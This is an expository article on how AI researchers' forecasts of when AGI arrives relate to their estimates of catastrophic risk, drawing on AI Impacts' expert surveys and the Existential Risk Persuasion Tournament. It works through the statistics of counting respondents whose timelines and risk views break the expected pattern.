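# Short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists in surveys of AI researchers

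## The two groups and how to count them

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers often ask when machines will be able to do most of the work that people now do, and how likely such machines are to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The answer to the first question is called a timeline. It is usually given as a median year, the year by which the respondent sees a 50% chance that the machines will exist. The answer to the second is a risk estimate, given as a probability. Most people in the field call the machines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most work, though survey organisers set that threshold in different places.

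A respondent can expect AGI soon or late and can expect it to go well or badly, which makes four possible combinations. Accounts of the debate over AI risk often describe only two of them, with people who expect AGI soon also expecting disaster and people who expect it late being relaxed about it.

| | Low risk estimate | High risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early date | Short-timeline optimist | On the expected diagonal |
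| Late date | On the expected diagonal | Long-timeline pessimist |

Short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists fall outside the expected diagonal, the pattern in which early dates go with high risk and late dates with low risk. "Optimist" refers only to the risk estimate. If the line between low and high risk is 10%, someone who sees a 5% chance of human extinction counts as an optimist, even if that chance worries them.

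### Why the off-diagonal groups matter

There is a reasonable argument that people who expect AGI sooner should also be more pessimistic. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made it in a comment on Heninger's *Against a General Factor of Doom* (2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He wrote that timelines and "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, "really should be heavily correlated", because if AGI comes early, the world has less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes.

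*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts rough numbers on this. It assumes that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) lowers that risk by about one percentage point. On this model, the risk is 37% if superintelligent AI arrives in 2035 and 7% if it arrives in 2065. The inputs are guesses, and the paper calls them very uncertain, but the structure is useful because it links risk directly to timelines. If everyone used this model with these inputs, each person's risk estimate would follow from their date, and nobody would be a short-timeline optimist or a long-timeline pessimist.

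People can leave the diagonal by disagreeing about either the starting risk or how much it falls each year. Suppose one person thinks alignment is fairly easy, starts at 10% and subtracts 0.2 percentage points a year. If that person expects AGI in 2032, their risk estimate is 8%. Another thinks alignment is very hard, starts at 80% and subtracts 0.5 points a year. If that person expects AGI in 2072, their estimate is 55%, about seven times as high despite the forty extra years.

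Both of these people think that delay makes AI safer. Counting the off-diagonal groups can therefore help test whether people disagree about risk mainly because they disagree about dates, but it can't settle whether an earlier arrival would be more dangerous. That depends on how one person's risk estimate changes across possible arrival dates. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked its users about this directly in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022), which has them forecast the risk separately for five arrival windows, the earliest ending in 2024 and the latest in 2099. A short-timeline optimist and a long-timeline pessimist could both forecast lower risk for later windows.

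There is also a reasonable case for expecting early dates to go with *lower* risk. It depends on takeoff, the speed at which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Heninger reads the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as thinking that short timelines go with slow takeoff. Kokotajlo agrees that gradual progress speeds up AI research sooner and so brings AGI closer, but he thinks a stronger effect is that if AGI is hard to build, it will arrive both later and more gradually. Someone who thinks the first effect is stronger can consistently expect AGI to arrive soon and in manageable steps, and so be a short-timeline optimist.

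A strong link between short timelines and high risk estimates would be hard to interpret too. Heninger worries that people first settle on an overall feeling of doom and then answer every specific question from it, which would make the two answers correlate even if neither influenced the other. Richard Korzekwa, replying to the essay, offered a less psychological explanation. Someone who pictures AGI as a state that current research will fall into by default, with little warning, has reasons to expect it to come soon and to go badly. The link therefore has at least three possible explanations, including that timelines drive risk estimates.

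Short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists are more informative than other respondents because their risk estimates did not come from their timelines alone. Their answers still need careful interpretation. Heninger spot-checked a few pairs of answers in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, found that they did not look correlated, and was unsure whether the respondents had several detailed models of the future or no model at all.

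### Conditional risk and risk by a date

Survey organisers word the danger question in two main ways, and the wording affects who ends up off the diagonal. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if people build AGI. Risk by a date is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens before, say, 2100. If a catastrophe of this kind requires AGI, the two connect through a simple product:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100 given AGI by then)

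Suppose two people both put the conditional risk at 10%, but one gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by 2100 and the other gives it 60%. Their risks by 2100 are 0.95 × 10% = 9.5% and 0.60 × 10% = 6%. The 3.5-point gap comes entirely from their timelines, since they agree on how dangerous AGI would be.

That gap is modest, and timelines alone cannot make it very large. Anyone whose median year for AGI is 2100 or earlier gives it at least a 50% chance by then, and nobody can give it more than 100%, so a difference in timelines can make one such person's risk estimate at most twice another's. Conditional risk has no such limit, since one person can put it at 0.1% and another at 90%. If two respondents with median years in this century differ tenfold in their risk by 2100, most of the difference has to come from how dangerous they think AGI would be once it exists.

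The limit weakens as the horizon gets closer. If two people both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AGI arrives, but one gives AGI an 80% chance by 2040 and the other gives it 10%, their risks by 2040 are 8% and 1%. This eightfold gap comes from timelines alone. A question about catastrophe in the next ten or twenty years is therefore partly a question about when AGI will arrive, and people with shorter timelines will tend to give higher answers.

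Asking about risk by a date can hide differences in how dangerous people think AGI would be. Suppose the same two people had both answered "10% by 2100". Dividing by their chances of AGI gives conditional risks of about 10.5% for the person at 95% and 16.7% for the person at 60%, so the one who expects AGI later is more worried about it. Late-arriving AGI also leaves fewer years before 2100 in which things can go wrong, which lowers that person's answer a little further. Long-timeline pessimists are therefore harder to find using risk by a date than using conditional risk.

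Published estimates mix the two kinds. *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the 21st century at about 10%, which is an estimate of risk by a given date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adopts this figure on the assumption that superintelligence is highly likely to arrive this century. If its arrival this century were unlikely, 10% would understate how dangerous Ord thinks the technology is.

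### Where to draw the lines

Counting the two groups requires cut-offs for "early" dates and "high" risk estimates, and there are two useful ways to set them. A median split uses the survey's own medians, so the half of respondents with the earlier dates counts as early and the half with the higher risk estimates counts as high-risk. Fixed cut-offs stay the same whoever is answering. Here, a date is early if the respondent's median year falls within 20 years of the survey, and a risk estimate is high if it is at least 10%. These are round numbers rather than natural boundaries, but they let a reader compare one group of respondents with another.

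The choice can reverse the result. Here are eight invented respondents, of the sort who might attend a conference on AI safety.

| Respondent | Years until AGI (median) | Risk estimate | Median split | Fixed cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 60% | on diagonal | on diagonal |
| B | 6 | 15% | short-timeline optimist | on diagonal |
| C | 8 | 12% | short-timeline optimist | on diagonal |
| D | 11 | 35% | on diagonal | on diagonal |
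| E | 14 | 50% | long-timeline pessimist | on diagonal |
| F | 17 | 25% | long-timeline pessimist | on diagonal |
| G | 30 | 20% | on diagonal | long-timeline pessimist |
| H | 45 | 2% | on diagonal | on diagonal |

The median forecast for AGI is 12.5 years away, and the median probability of catastrophe is 22.5%. Splitting at the medians puts four of the eight respondents in the two off-diagonal groups, while the fixed cut-offs put one there. No respondent is in those groups under both rules. Respondent B, who expects AGI in six years and gives a 15% chance of catastrophe, is an optimist only relative to the other respondents. Respondent G is a pessimist by most people's standards, but not relative to the other respondents.

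A median split also makes the two off-diagonal groups the same size, unless there are ties at the median. Half the respondents are early and half are low-risk, so if 20% are early and low-risk, 30% must be early and high-risk, which leaves 20% for late and high-risk. A median split can therefore show how many people break the pattern, but not whether short-timeline optimists outnumber long-timeline pessimists, which fixed cut-offs can show.

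The medical statisticians Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, point out that the sample median differs from study to study, so results based on it are hard to compare. People just either side of the line are also classed as very different when they are nearly the same. In the example above, C and D are three years apart, as are D and E, but C and D both count as early while E counts as late. Altman and Royston add that splitting a variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data.

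Heavner, Phillips and colleagues (2010) showed in *Dichotomization* how much the choice of cut-off can change a finding. They took body mass index and cholesterol readings for 19,340 American adults and calculated an odds ratio, the odds of high cholesterol among heavier people divided by the odds among lighter people. A ratio of 1 would mean no link. With the cut-off between heavier and lighter at an index of 25, the ratio was 1.7; at 30, it was 1.2. Moving the cut-off within the middle half of the sample produced ratios from 1.1 to 1.9, or from almost no link to a substantial one. They recommended publishing the result for a range of cut-offs. Counting by two rules is a cruder version of this, and where the rules disagree about a survey, the disagreement is part of the finding.

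### Correlation, and how many people break the pattern by chance

A correlation needs no cut-offs. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of answers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A value of 0 means there is no straight-line link, and 1 or −1 means that every point lies on the line. The timeline–risk correlation pairs each respondent's median year with their risk estimate. It is negative when earlier dates go with higher risk, which is the expected direction. Let *r* be this correlation with its sign reversed, so that a correlation of −0.25 becomes *r* = 0.25.

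A moderate correlation between two answers leaves most of the variation in each unexplained. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation in one answer that a linear prediction from the other explains, which is about 6% at *r* = 0.25 and 25% at *r* = 0.5.

There is a formula for turning *r* into a number of people, under one assumption: the two answers follow a joint bell curve, meaning that a plot of all the respondents forms an oval cloud, densest in the middle. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the key step, a result that statisticians usually call Sheppard's theorem. The chance that a person is above the median on both answers is

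¼ × (1 + (2/π) × arcsin *r*)

where arcsin *r* is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*. Measure dates by how early they are, and "above the median on both" means early and high-risk. By symmetry, the share who are late and low-risk is the same. Adding the two gives everyone on the diagonal, ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, and the rest are off it:

share off the diagonal = ½ − arcsin(*r*)/π

The arcsine comes from the angle between the two median lines. When *r* = 0, the cloud is round and the lines cut it into equal quarters. A positive *r* stretches the cloud into a tilted oval. Squashing the oval back into a circle changes the angle between the lines, widening the early-and-high wedge by arcsin *r*. In a round cloud, a wedge's share of the people equals its share of the full circle.

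| Strength of link (*r*) | Share off the diagonal | Each off-diagonal group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 42% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 7% |

If the two answers are unrelated, a median split on each still puts half the respondents off the diagonal. A correlation of 0.25 lowers that share only to about 42%, and a correlation of 0.5, which most social scientists would call strong, lowers it to a third. A quarter requires a correlation of about 0.71. So a headline such as "four in ten researchers break the pattern" is not evidence against a correlation, because a weak one in the expected direction produces roughly that share. A share well under a third or well over a half would be surprising.

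Under the bell-curve assumption, the share off the diagonal is also the chance that, of two respondents picked at random, the one who expects AGI sooner has the lower risk estimate. At *r* = 0.25, that chance is 42%, so the one who expects AGI sooner is more worried 58% of the time.

A median split of 100 people's answers cannot reliably distinguish a weak link from none. If the two answers are unrelated, about 40 to 60 people will fall off the diagonal in 19 samples out of 20, and a true correlation of 0.25 predicts 42, which is inside that range. The correlation itself is better at this because it uses every answer in full. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* (Morera, Dane'el and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the loss from splitting. Among 612 students, the correlation between health literacy and accuracy in reading food labels was 0.30, but it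 fell to 0.14 when the researchers sorted the literacy scores into "low" and "high".

The bell-curve assumption is also a concern because real answers are lopsided. A few people put AGI centuries away, and many put the risk near zero. The formula can still hold, since a median split depends only on which side of the median each person falls. If stretching the scales (by taking logarithms, say) would turn the answers into a joint bell curve, the formula holds for the correlation on the stretched scales. But organisers usually calculate correlations on the raw years, where one respondent who answers "3000" can dominate the result. Round numbers cause a separate problem. If the median risk estimate is 5% and a quarter of respondents wrote exactly 5%, calling them low-risk rather than high-risk moves a quarter of the sample from one group to the other.

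The formula applies only to median splits. *The Bivariate Normal Integral via Owen's T Function* (2023) shows that when one of the lines moves off the median, an infinite series of corrections has to be added to the arcsine term. The fifty-fifty baseline no longer holds either. Suppose 80% of respondents count as early under the fixed cut-offs, 20% count as high-risk, and the answers are unrelated. Then 80% × 80% = 64% are short-timeline optimists and 20% × 20% = 4% are long-timeline pessimists, so 68% fall into the two groups by chance. If 80% are early and 80% are high-risk, the chance figure is 32%. A share of 40% would therefore be far below chance in the first survey and somewhat above it in the second.

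### What a direct count requires

A direct count needs the same person's answers to both the date question and the risk question. Survey organisers often publish only the totals for each question. Some put the two questions to different respondents to keep the questionnaire short, in which case no paired answers exist.

The totals for each question loosely limit the combined size of the two groups. Suppose 80% of respondents give early dates and 30% give high risk estimates. If every high-risk respondent also gives an early date, the two groups together make up 50% of the sample, which is the minimum. If only 10% of respondents are both early and high-risk, the smallest possible overlap, the two groups make up 90%. If the answers are unrelated, they make up 62%. With a median split on each question, half of respondents are early and half are high-risk by construction, so the combined share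 could be anything from zero to 100%.

Counting the groups also requires knowing how the questions were worded. For the date, that means the definition of AGI and whether the organisers asked for a year or for a probability by a given year. For the risk, it means which catastrophe they described and whether they asked about it conditionally, by a date or with no time limit. The same views can put a person in different groups depending on the question. Under the fixed cut-offs, the two people with the same 10% conditional risk are both high-risk if the question is conditional. If it is about risk by 2100, they answer 9.5% and 6%, and both are low-risk. Suppose the person who gives AGI a 95% chance by 2100 has an early median year, and the person who gives it 60% has a late one. The second is then a long-timeline pessimist under the conditional question, and the first is a short-timeline optimist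 under the question about 2100.

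## AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest-running survey to ask AI researchers about both AI timelines and AI risk. AI Impacts, the group that published Heninger's essay, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and Katja Grace led it each time. It goes to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues, few of whom specialise in AI risk. In 2023, only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

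### Four rounds since 2016

For the date question, respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, assuming that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the risk question, respondents suppose that HLMI exists and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

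| Round | People invited | Responses | 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome in the first round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the same median in the third. The years in the table come from averaged forecasts. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, so the median respondent's own 50% year can differ from the one in the table.

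In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon". They have since been published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The 2023 round is still the largest of the four, and its anonymised answers are public.

Between 2022 and 2023, the respondents as a group became less pessimistic even as their timelines shortened, contrary to the expected link between short timelines and pessimism. The 50% date moved 13 years earlier, but the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. In the model from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, each year by which timelines shorten adds about one percentage point of risk, so the mean would have risen by about 13 points.

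This comparison is imperfect because the two rounds drew on different people and the 2023 round added four venues, although Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two conferences answered much like the rest. The fall in estimated risk may also be peculiar to one question, because the means for two other questions that asked directly about extinction hardly changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2% and from 20.5% to 19.4%. Still, estimates did not rise by anything close to 13 points on any of the three questions.

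### Who can be paired in the 2023 round

AI Impacts collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. In October 2023 it offered each person $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. Of those contacted, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

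To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. The HLMI date question received 1,714 usable answers. Another 774 people gave dates for the full automation of labour, a similar milestone that drew much later answers. Everyone was asked how good or bad HLMI would be and had to answer to continue, so that question has 2,704 answers.

Between 1,640 and 1,714 respondents gave both an HLMI date and an answer to the impact question. Of the 2,778 respondents, 2,704 answered the impact question, so at most 74 of the 1,714 who gave an HLMI date could have skipped it.

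The sample of 1,640 pairs is large enough to detect even a weak link, since the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.05 either way. When both answers are split at the median, the margin on the share of people off the diagonal is about 2.5 percentage points. A correlation of 0.25 would move that share by about 8 points, well outside the margin.

### What the respondents answered

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the results page for the round, gives the answers to the impact question.

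| Long-run outcome if HLMI exists | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good overall | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad overall | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The question assumes that HLMI "will at some point exist", so the answers are conditional risks, and expecting HLMI later does not automatically lower them.

About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 38% gave it at least 10%, and 10% gave it at least 25%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 25% of respondents in the 2022 round put the chance at zero.

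Grace and colleagues use "net optimist" for someone who thinks good outcomes are more likely than bad ones. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents were net optimists, but 48% of these, or about a third of the whole sample, still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A net optimist therefore doesn't necessarily have a low risk estimate. For example, a researcher who gives a 70% chance to good outcomes and 15% to an extremely bad one is a net optimist but is also above a 10% threshold for extreme risk.

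AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether they set a deadline.

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
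| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two points. This is consistent with most respondents expecting HLMI well within a century, since the deadline would then exclude little of the risk. Unlike the impact question, these three questions are not conditional on HLMI existing.

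The means are hard to reconcile. The impact question covers any extremely bad outcome, with extinction as the example, and its mean is 9%. The direct questions cover a narrower set of outcomes, yet their means are between 14% and 19%. It's also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts notes that some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and that the survey does not separate literal extinction from other outcomes that respondents considered about as bad.

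The dates forecast in the 2023 survey are now outdated. AI Impacts asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-unsolved mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human input. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. About 24 years before that date, The Decoder (May 2026), in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Researchers who answered the HLMI question today would probably give earlier years, as the title of the 2024 results suggests. The 2023 answers can still help show whether researchers who expected HLMI sooner than their colleagues were also more worried about it.

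### The missing cross-tabulation

No published analysis of these surveys appears to report the correlation between respondents' timelines and their risk estimates, or to count how many people gave each combination of the two. In their papers, Grace and colleagues analyze the two questions separately. Heninger's spot check of the 2022 answers covered only a few pairs.

Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) is the most thorough reanalysis of the dates forecast in the 2023 survey. He rebuilt AI Impacts' calculations in open-source code and tested how much the results depend on the way forecasts are combined. He deliberately left out the questions about whether AI's impact would be good or bad, so his work does not show how answers to those questions relate to the forecast dates.

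Anyone could do the missing analysis. AI Impacts has posted the anonymised 2023 answers, and *2022 AI expert survey results*, which announced the previous round, links to that year's data and invites readers to analyse it. The main difficulty would be that some people gave extremely distant dates. In Adamczewski's figures, among people who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years away, but the mean was about 1,310 years. The handful of people responsible for that gap would dominate an ordinary correlation. Ranking the answers from earliest to latest before correlating them would solve this.

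Half the respondents gave years, and the other half gave probabilities for set years, which produced later dates. An analyst would need to find the median date for each half separately. Otherwise, many people would count as early or late only because of which version of the question they got.

### Limits calculated from the published shares

The published totals are enough to work out how large the groups of short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists could be. Nobody has counted either group directly, so every figure that follows is a calculation.

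Respondents who gave an HLMI date can be split at the median date, with 50% early and 50% late. The dividing line for risk is a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, because AI Impacts published the share of respondents who gave at least that probability. This makes 38% high-risk and 62% low-risk. The 38% comes from everyone who answered the impact question, but AI Impacts chose at random who was asked for a date, so the share among people who gave an HLMI date should be within about two points of it.

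Let *x* be the share of people who are both early and high-risk. Then:

short-timeline optimists = 50% − *x*

long-timeline pessimists = 38% − *x*

The overlap *x* can be anything from zero to 38%, so short-timeline optimists make up between 12% and 50% of the sample, and long-timeline pessimists between 0% and 38%. Both shares are highest if no early respondent is high-risk, and lowest if every high-risk respondent is early.

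Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *x*, so short-timeline optimists outnumber long-timeline pessimists by 12 percentage points regardless of how dates and risk are linked. A median split on both answers would hide this difference.

A narrower estimate requires an assumption about how respondents' timelines relate to their risk estimates. If the two are unrelated, *x* is 50% × 38% = 19%, so 31% of respondents are short-timeline optimists and 19% are long-timeline pessimists.

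Now suppose the answers are weakly linked in the expected direction, with *r* = 0.25, and follow a joint bell curve. The arcsine formula does not apply, because the risk line is no longer at the median. For a weak link, the overlap grows by approximately *r* times the product of the standard bell curve's heights at the two lines. The height is 0.399 at the date line, which is at the median, and 0.381 at the risk line, which 38% of people exceed. The increase is 0.25 × 0.399 × 0.381 = 0.038, or 3.8 points, which brings *x* to about 23%. A more exact calculation adds less than a tenth of a point. Short-timeline optimists are then about 27% of respondents and long-timeline pessimists about 15%.

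The same steps work with a risk line of 5%, which 58% of respondents met or exceeded.

| Assumed link | Optimists, 10% line | Pessimists, 10% line | Optimists, 5% line | Pessimists, 5% line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (full range) | 12–50% | 0–38% | 0–42% | 8–50% |
| None (*r* = 0) | 31% | 19% | 21% | 29% |
| Weak (*r* = 0.25) | 27% | 15% | 17% | 25% |
| Strong (*r* = 0.5) | 23% | 11% | 13% | 21% |

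With the line between low and high risk at 10%, short-timeline optimists outnumber long-timeline pessimists, but the reverse is true at 5%. This is because one respondent in five gave a chance of at least 5% but less than 10%, which counts as low risk under the first line and high risk under the second.

The gap is also smaller on the questions that ask directly about extinction. With the cutoff at 10%, the same subtraction shows short-timeline optimists ahead by 9 points when the question sets a 100-year deadline and by 3 points when it sets none. Long-timeline pessimists are ahead by about a point when the question names human inability to control AI as the cause.

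The combined size of the two groups varies much less. With either risk line, they make up about 50% of the sample if there is no correlation, 42% if it is weak and 34% if it is strong. If the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, at least a third of the machine-learning researchers in this survey belong to one of the two groups, unless the correlation is stronger than 0.5.

### A fixed line for dates

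The calculations so far use the survey's own median date. The fixed cut-offs instead count a date as early if the respondent gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, which means by 2043 for this round. AI Impacts did not publish the share of respondents who meet this test, but Adamczewski gives enough of the raw answers to set limits on it.

Among the people who gave years, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and 85% gave 50 years or less. So between half and about 85% of them count as early. Among the people who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and only about 15% put it at 75% or higher. So between 15% and 50% of them count as early. Averaging the two halves gives an early share of between a third and two thirds.

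The result depends heavily on where in that range the true share lies. If expected dates are unrelated to views on risk and a third of respondents are early, about 20% of all respondents are short-timeline optimists and 26% are long-timeline pessimists. If two thirds are early, the shares are about 42% and 12%. Expected dates have since moved closer, so a fixed 20-year line would probably now put more researchers in the early group, and some who counted as long-timeline pessimists in 2023 would no longer do so.

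### Evidence about the link

Some published comparisons between groups of respondents give a hint about the correlation, and the clearest is by where people studied. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Their median answer to the direct extinction questions was 10%, against 5% for people who studied in North America or Europe. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers educated in Asia gave significantly earlier dates than those educated in North America.

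The group with earlier dates also gave higher risks, which on its face supports the expected link between short timelines and pessimism. But the impact question does not show the same link. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region, and the Asian-educated group gave a higher median chance than the North American group to an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%) and a lower one to an outcome that was bad on balance (10% against 15%). So researchers who studied in Asia, who gave earlier dates, look worried on one kind of question and somewhat hopeful on the other.

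Even the first pattern would not show that earlier dates make people more worried. If researchers in two regions give different dates and different risk estimates, pooling them creates a correlation, even if dates and risk are unrelated within each region. Whatever makes the regions differ (culture, how people understand the English wording, or the kind of AI work they do) could affect both answers.

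Müller and Bostrom (2016) found the same pattern between groups in an older poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. People at two AGI conferences gave a median date of 2040 for machines that could do most human jobs and a mean chance of 24% for existential catastrophe. A group of highly cited AI researchers gave 2050 and 8%.

In the 2023 survey, how long respondents had worked in their field had no significant effect on when they expected HLMI. Among those with 20 or more years in their current field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. A difference in timelines is therefore unlikely to explain why the most experienced researchers were less worried.

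The argument that people with shorter timelines should be more pessimistic also assumes that haste is dangerous, and these researchers are divided about that. AI Impacts asked 675 of them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed. Someone who prefers faster progress may still think it adds some risk, since the question covers the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. But if most of these researchers thought that having less time to prepare was the main source of danger, more of them would presumably have chosen slower progress.

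The typical respondent also does not expect a sudden jump once HLMI arrives. The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. A researcher with these views can expect HLMI soon and still expect decades to adapt to it, much as in the argument that links short timelines to slow takeoff.

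### Who declined to take part

AI Impacts had a response rate of 15%, and the people who did not respond may hold different views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that this kind of wording promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. If many sceptics also declined, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are.

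AI Impacts has answered this criticism. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Few sceptics could therefore have dropped out once they had started answering.

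To check who had responded, AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, authors with at least 1,000 citations 69% and people in Asia 84%. AI Impacts points out that the lower response rate in Asia counts against the critics. Researchers who studied in Asia gave earlier dates and higher extinction risks, so including more of them would have made the survey's dates earlier and its risk estimates higher.

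Its most direct evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. These people are unlikely to have joined because they worry about AI risk, so enthusiasts cannot be the reason that the median reaches 5%. The preprint also reports that 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a chance above 10%. That figure is best ignored, because it would put the group's median above 10%, while the preprint's own table of medians has it at 5%.

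The remaining worry is that some people declined because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who did not want to take part why. Two of the twelve who replied gave reasons that included concern about how others would use such research, for instance to argue for slowing AI down. AI Impacts took this to suggest that opinions might explain about 10% of refusals, and thought even that unlikely.

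Suppose that 10% of the 85% who did not respond stayed away because of their opinions. They would make up 8.5% of everyone AI Impacts reached. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the share giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to 35%, and the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%. The median would stay at 5%. If the proportion who stayed away because of their opinions were instead two in twelve, as among the people who replied, the share giving at least 5% would fall to just under 50%, and the median would drop below 5%. Twelve replies are too few to choose between these cases, but the cases show that the 5% median has only a moderate margin of safety.

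The estimates for the off-diagonal groups also depend on what dates the missing people would have given. Someone who dismisses talk of AI catastrophe may also think that HLMI is remote, which would put them in the late, low-risk group on the expected diagonal. If all of the missing 8.5% held those views and the date line stayed where it is, the no-link estimates of 31% and 19% would fall to about 28% and 17%. AI Impacts thinks that AI safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part. If they tend to be early and high-risk, they are on the diagonal too, and their overrepresentation would make the off-diagonal groups look smaller than they are. The two distortions would partly cancel out.

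## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, argued about them in teams and revised their answers. This was a much slower method than AI Impacts' 2023 questionnaire, which took researchers about a quarter of an hour. Some of the tournament's questions covered the arrival of advanced AI and others the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so it collected both kinds of forecast needed to count short-timeline optimists and long-timeline pessimists.

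### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters had records of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within a few years. The experts specialised in fields relevant to human survival, about 30 of them in AI.

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The numbers must be swapped, because her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the question on AI extinction.

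Over four stages, participants worked in teams to refine their forecasts and explain them in writing, and the institute gave prizes for good reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so for questions running past 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast and earned a better score for closer predictions.

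Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, and that the experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. The institute later ran a smaller project that paired concerned participants with sceptics to find out where they disagreed.

### The two groups' dates and risk estimates

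Participants forecast when developers would first train and publicly test a system the institute called "advanced AI". The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems at job-interview level, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. This is a lower bar than AI Impacts' HLMI, which covers every task.

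The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the medians for dates, and her companion post gives those for risk.

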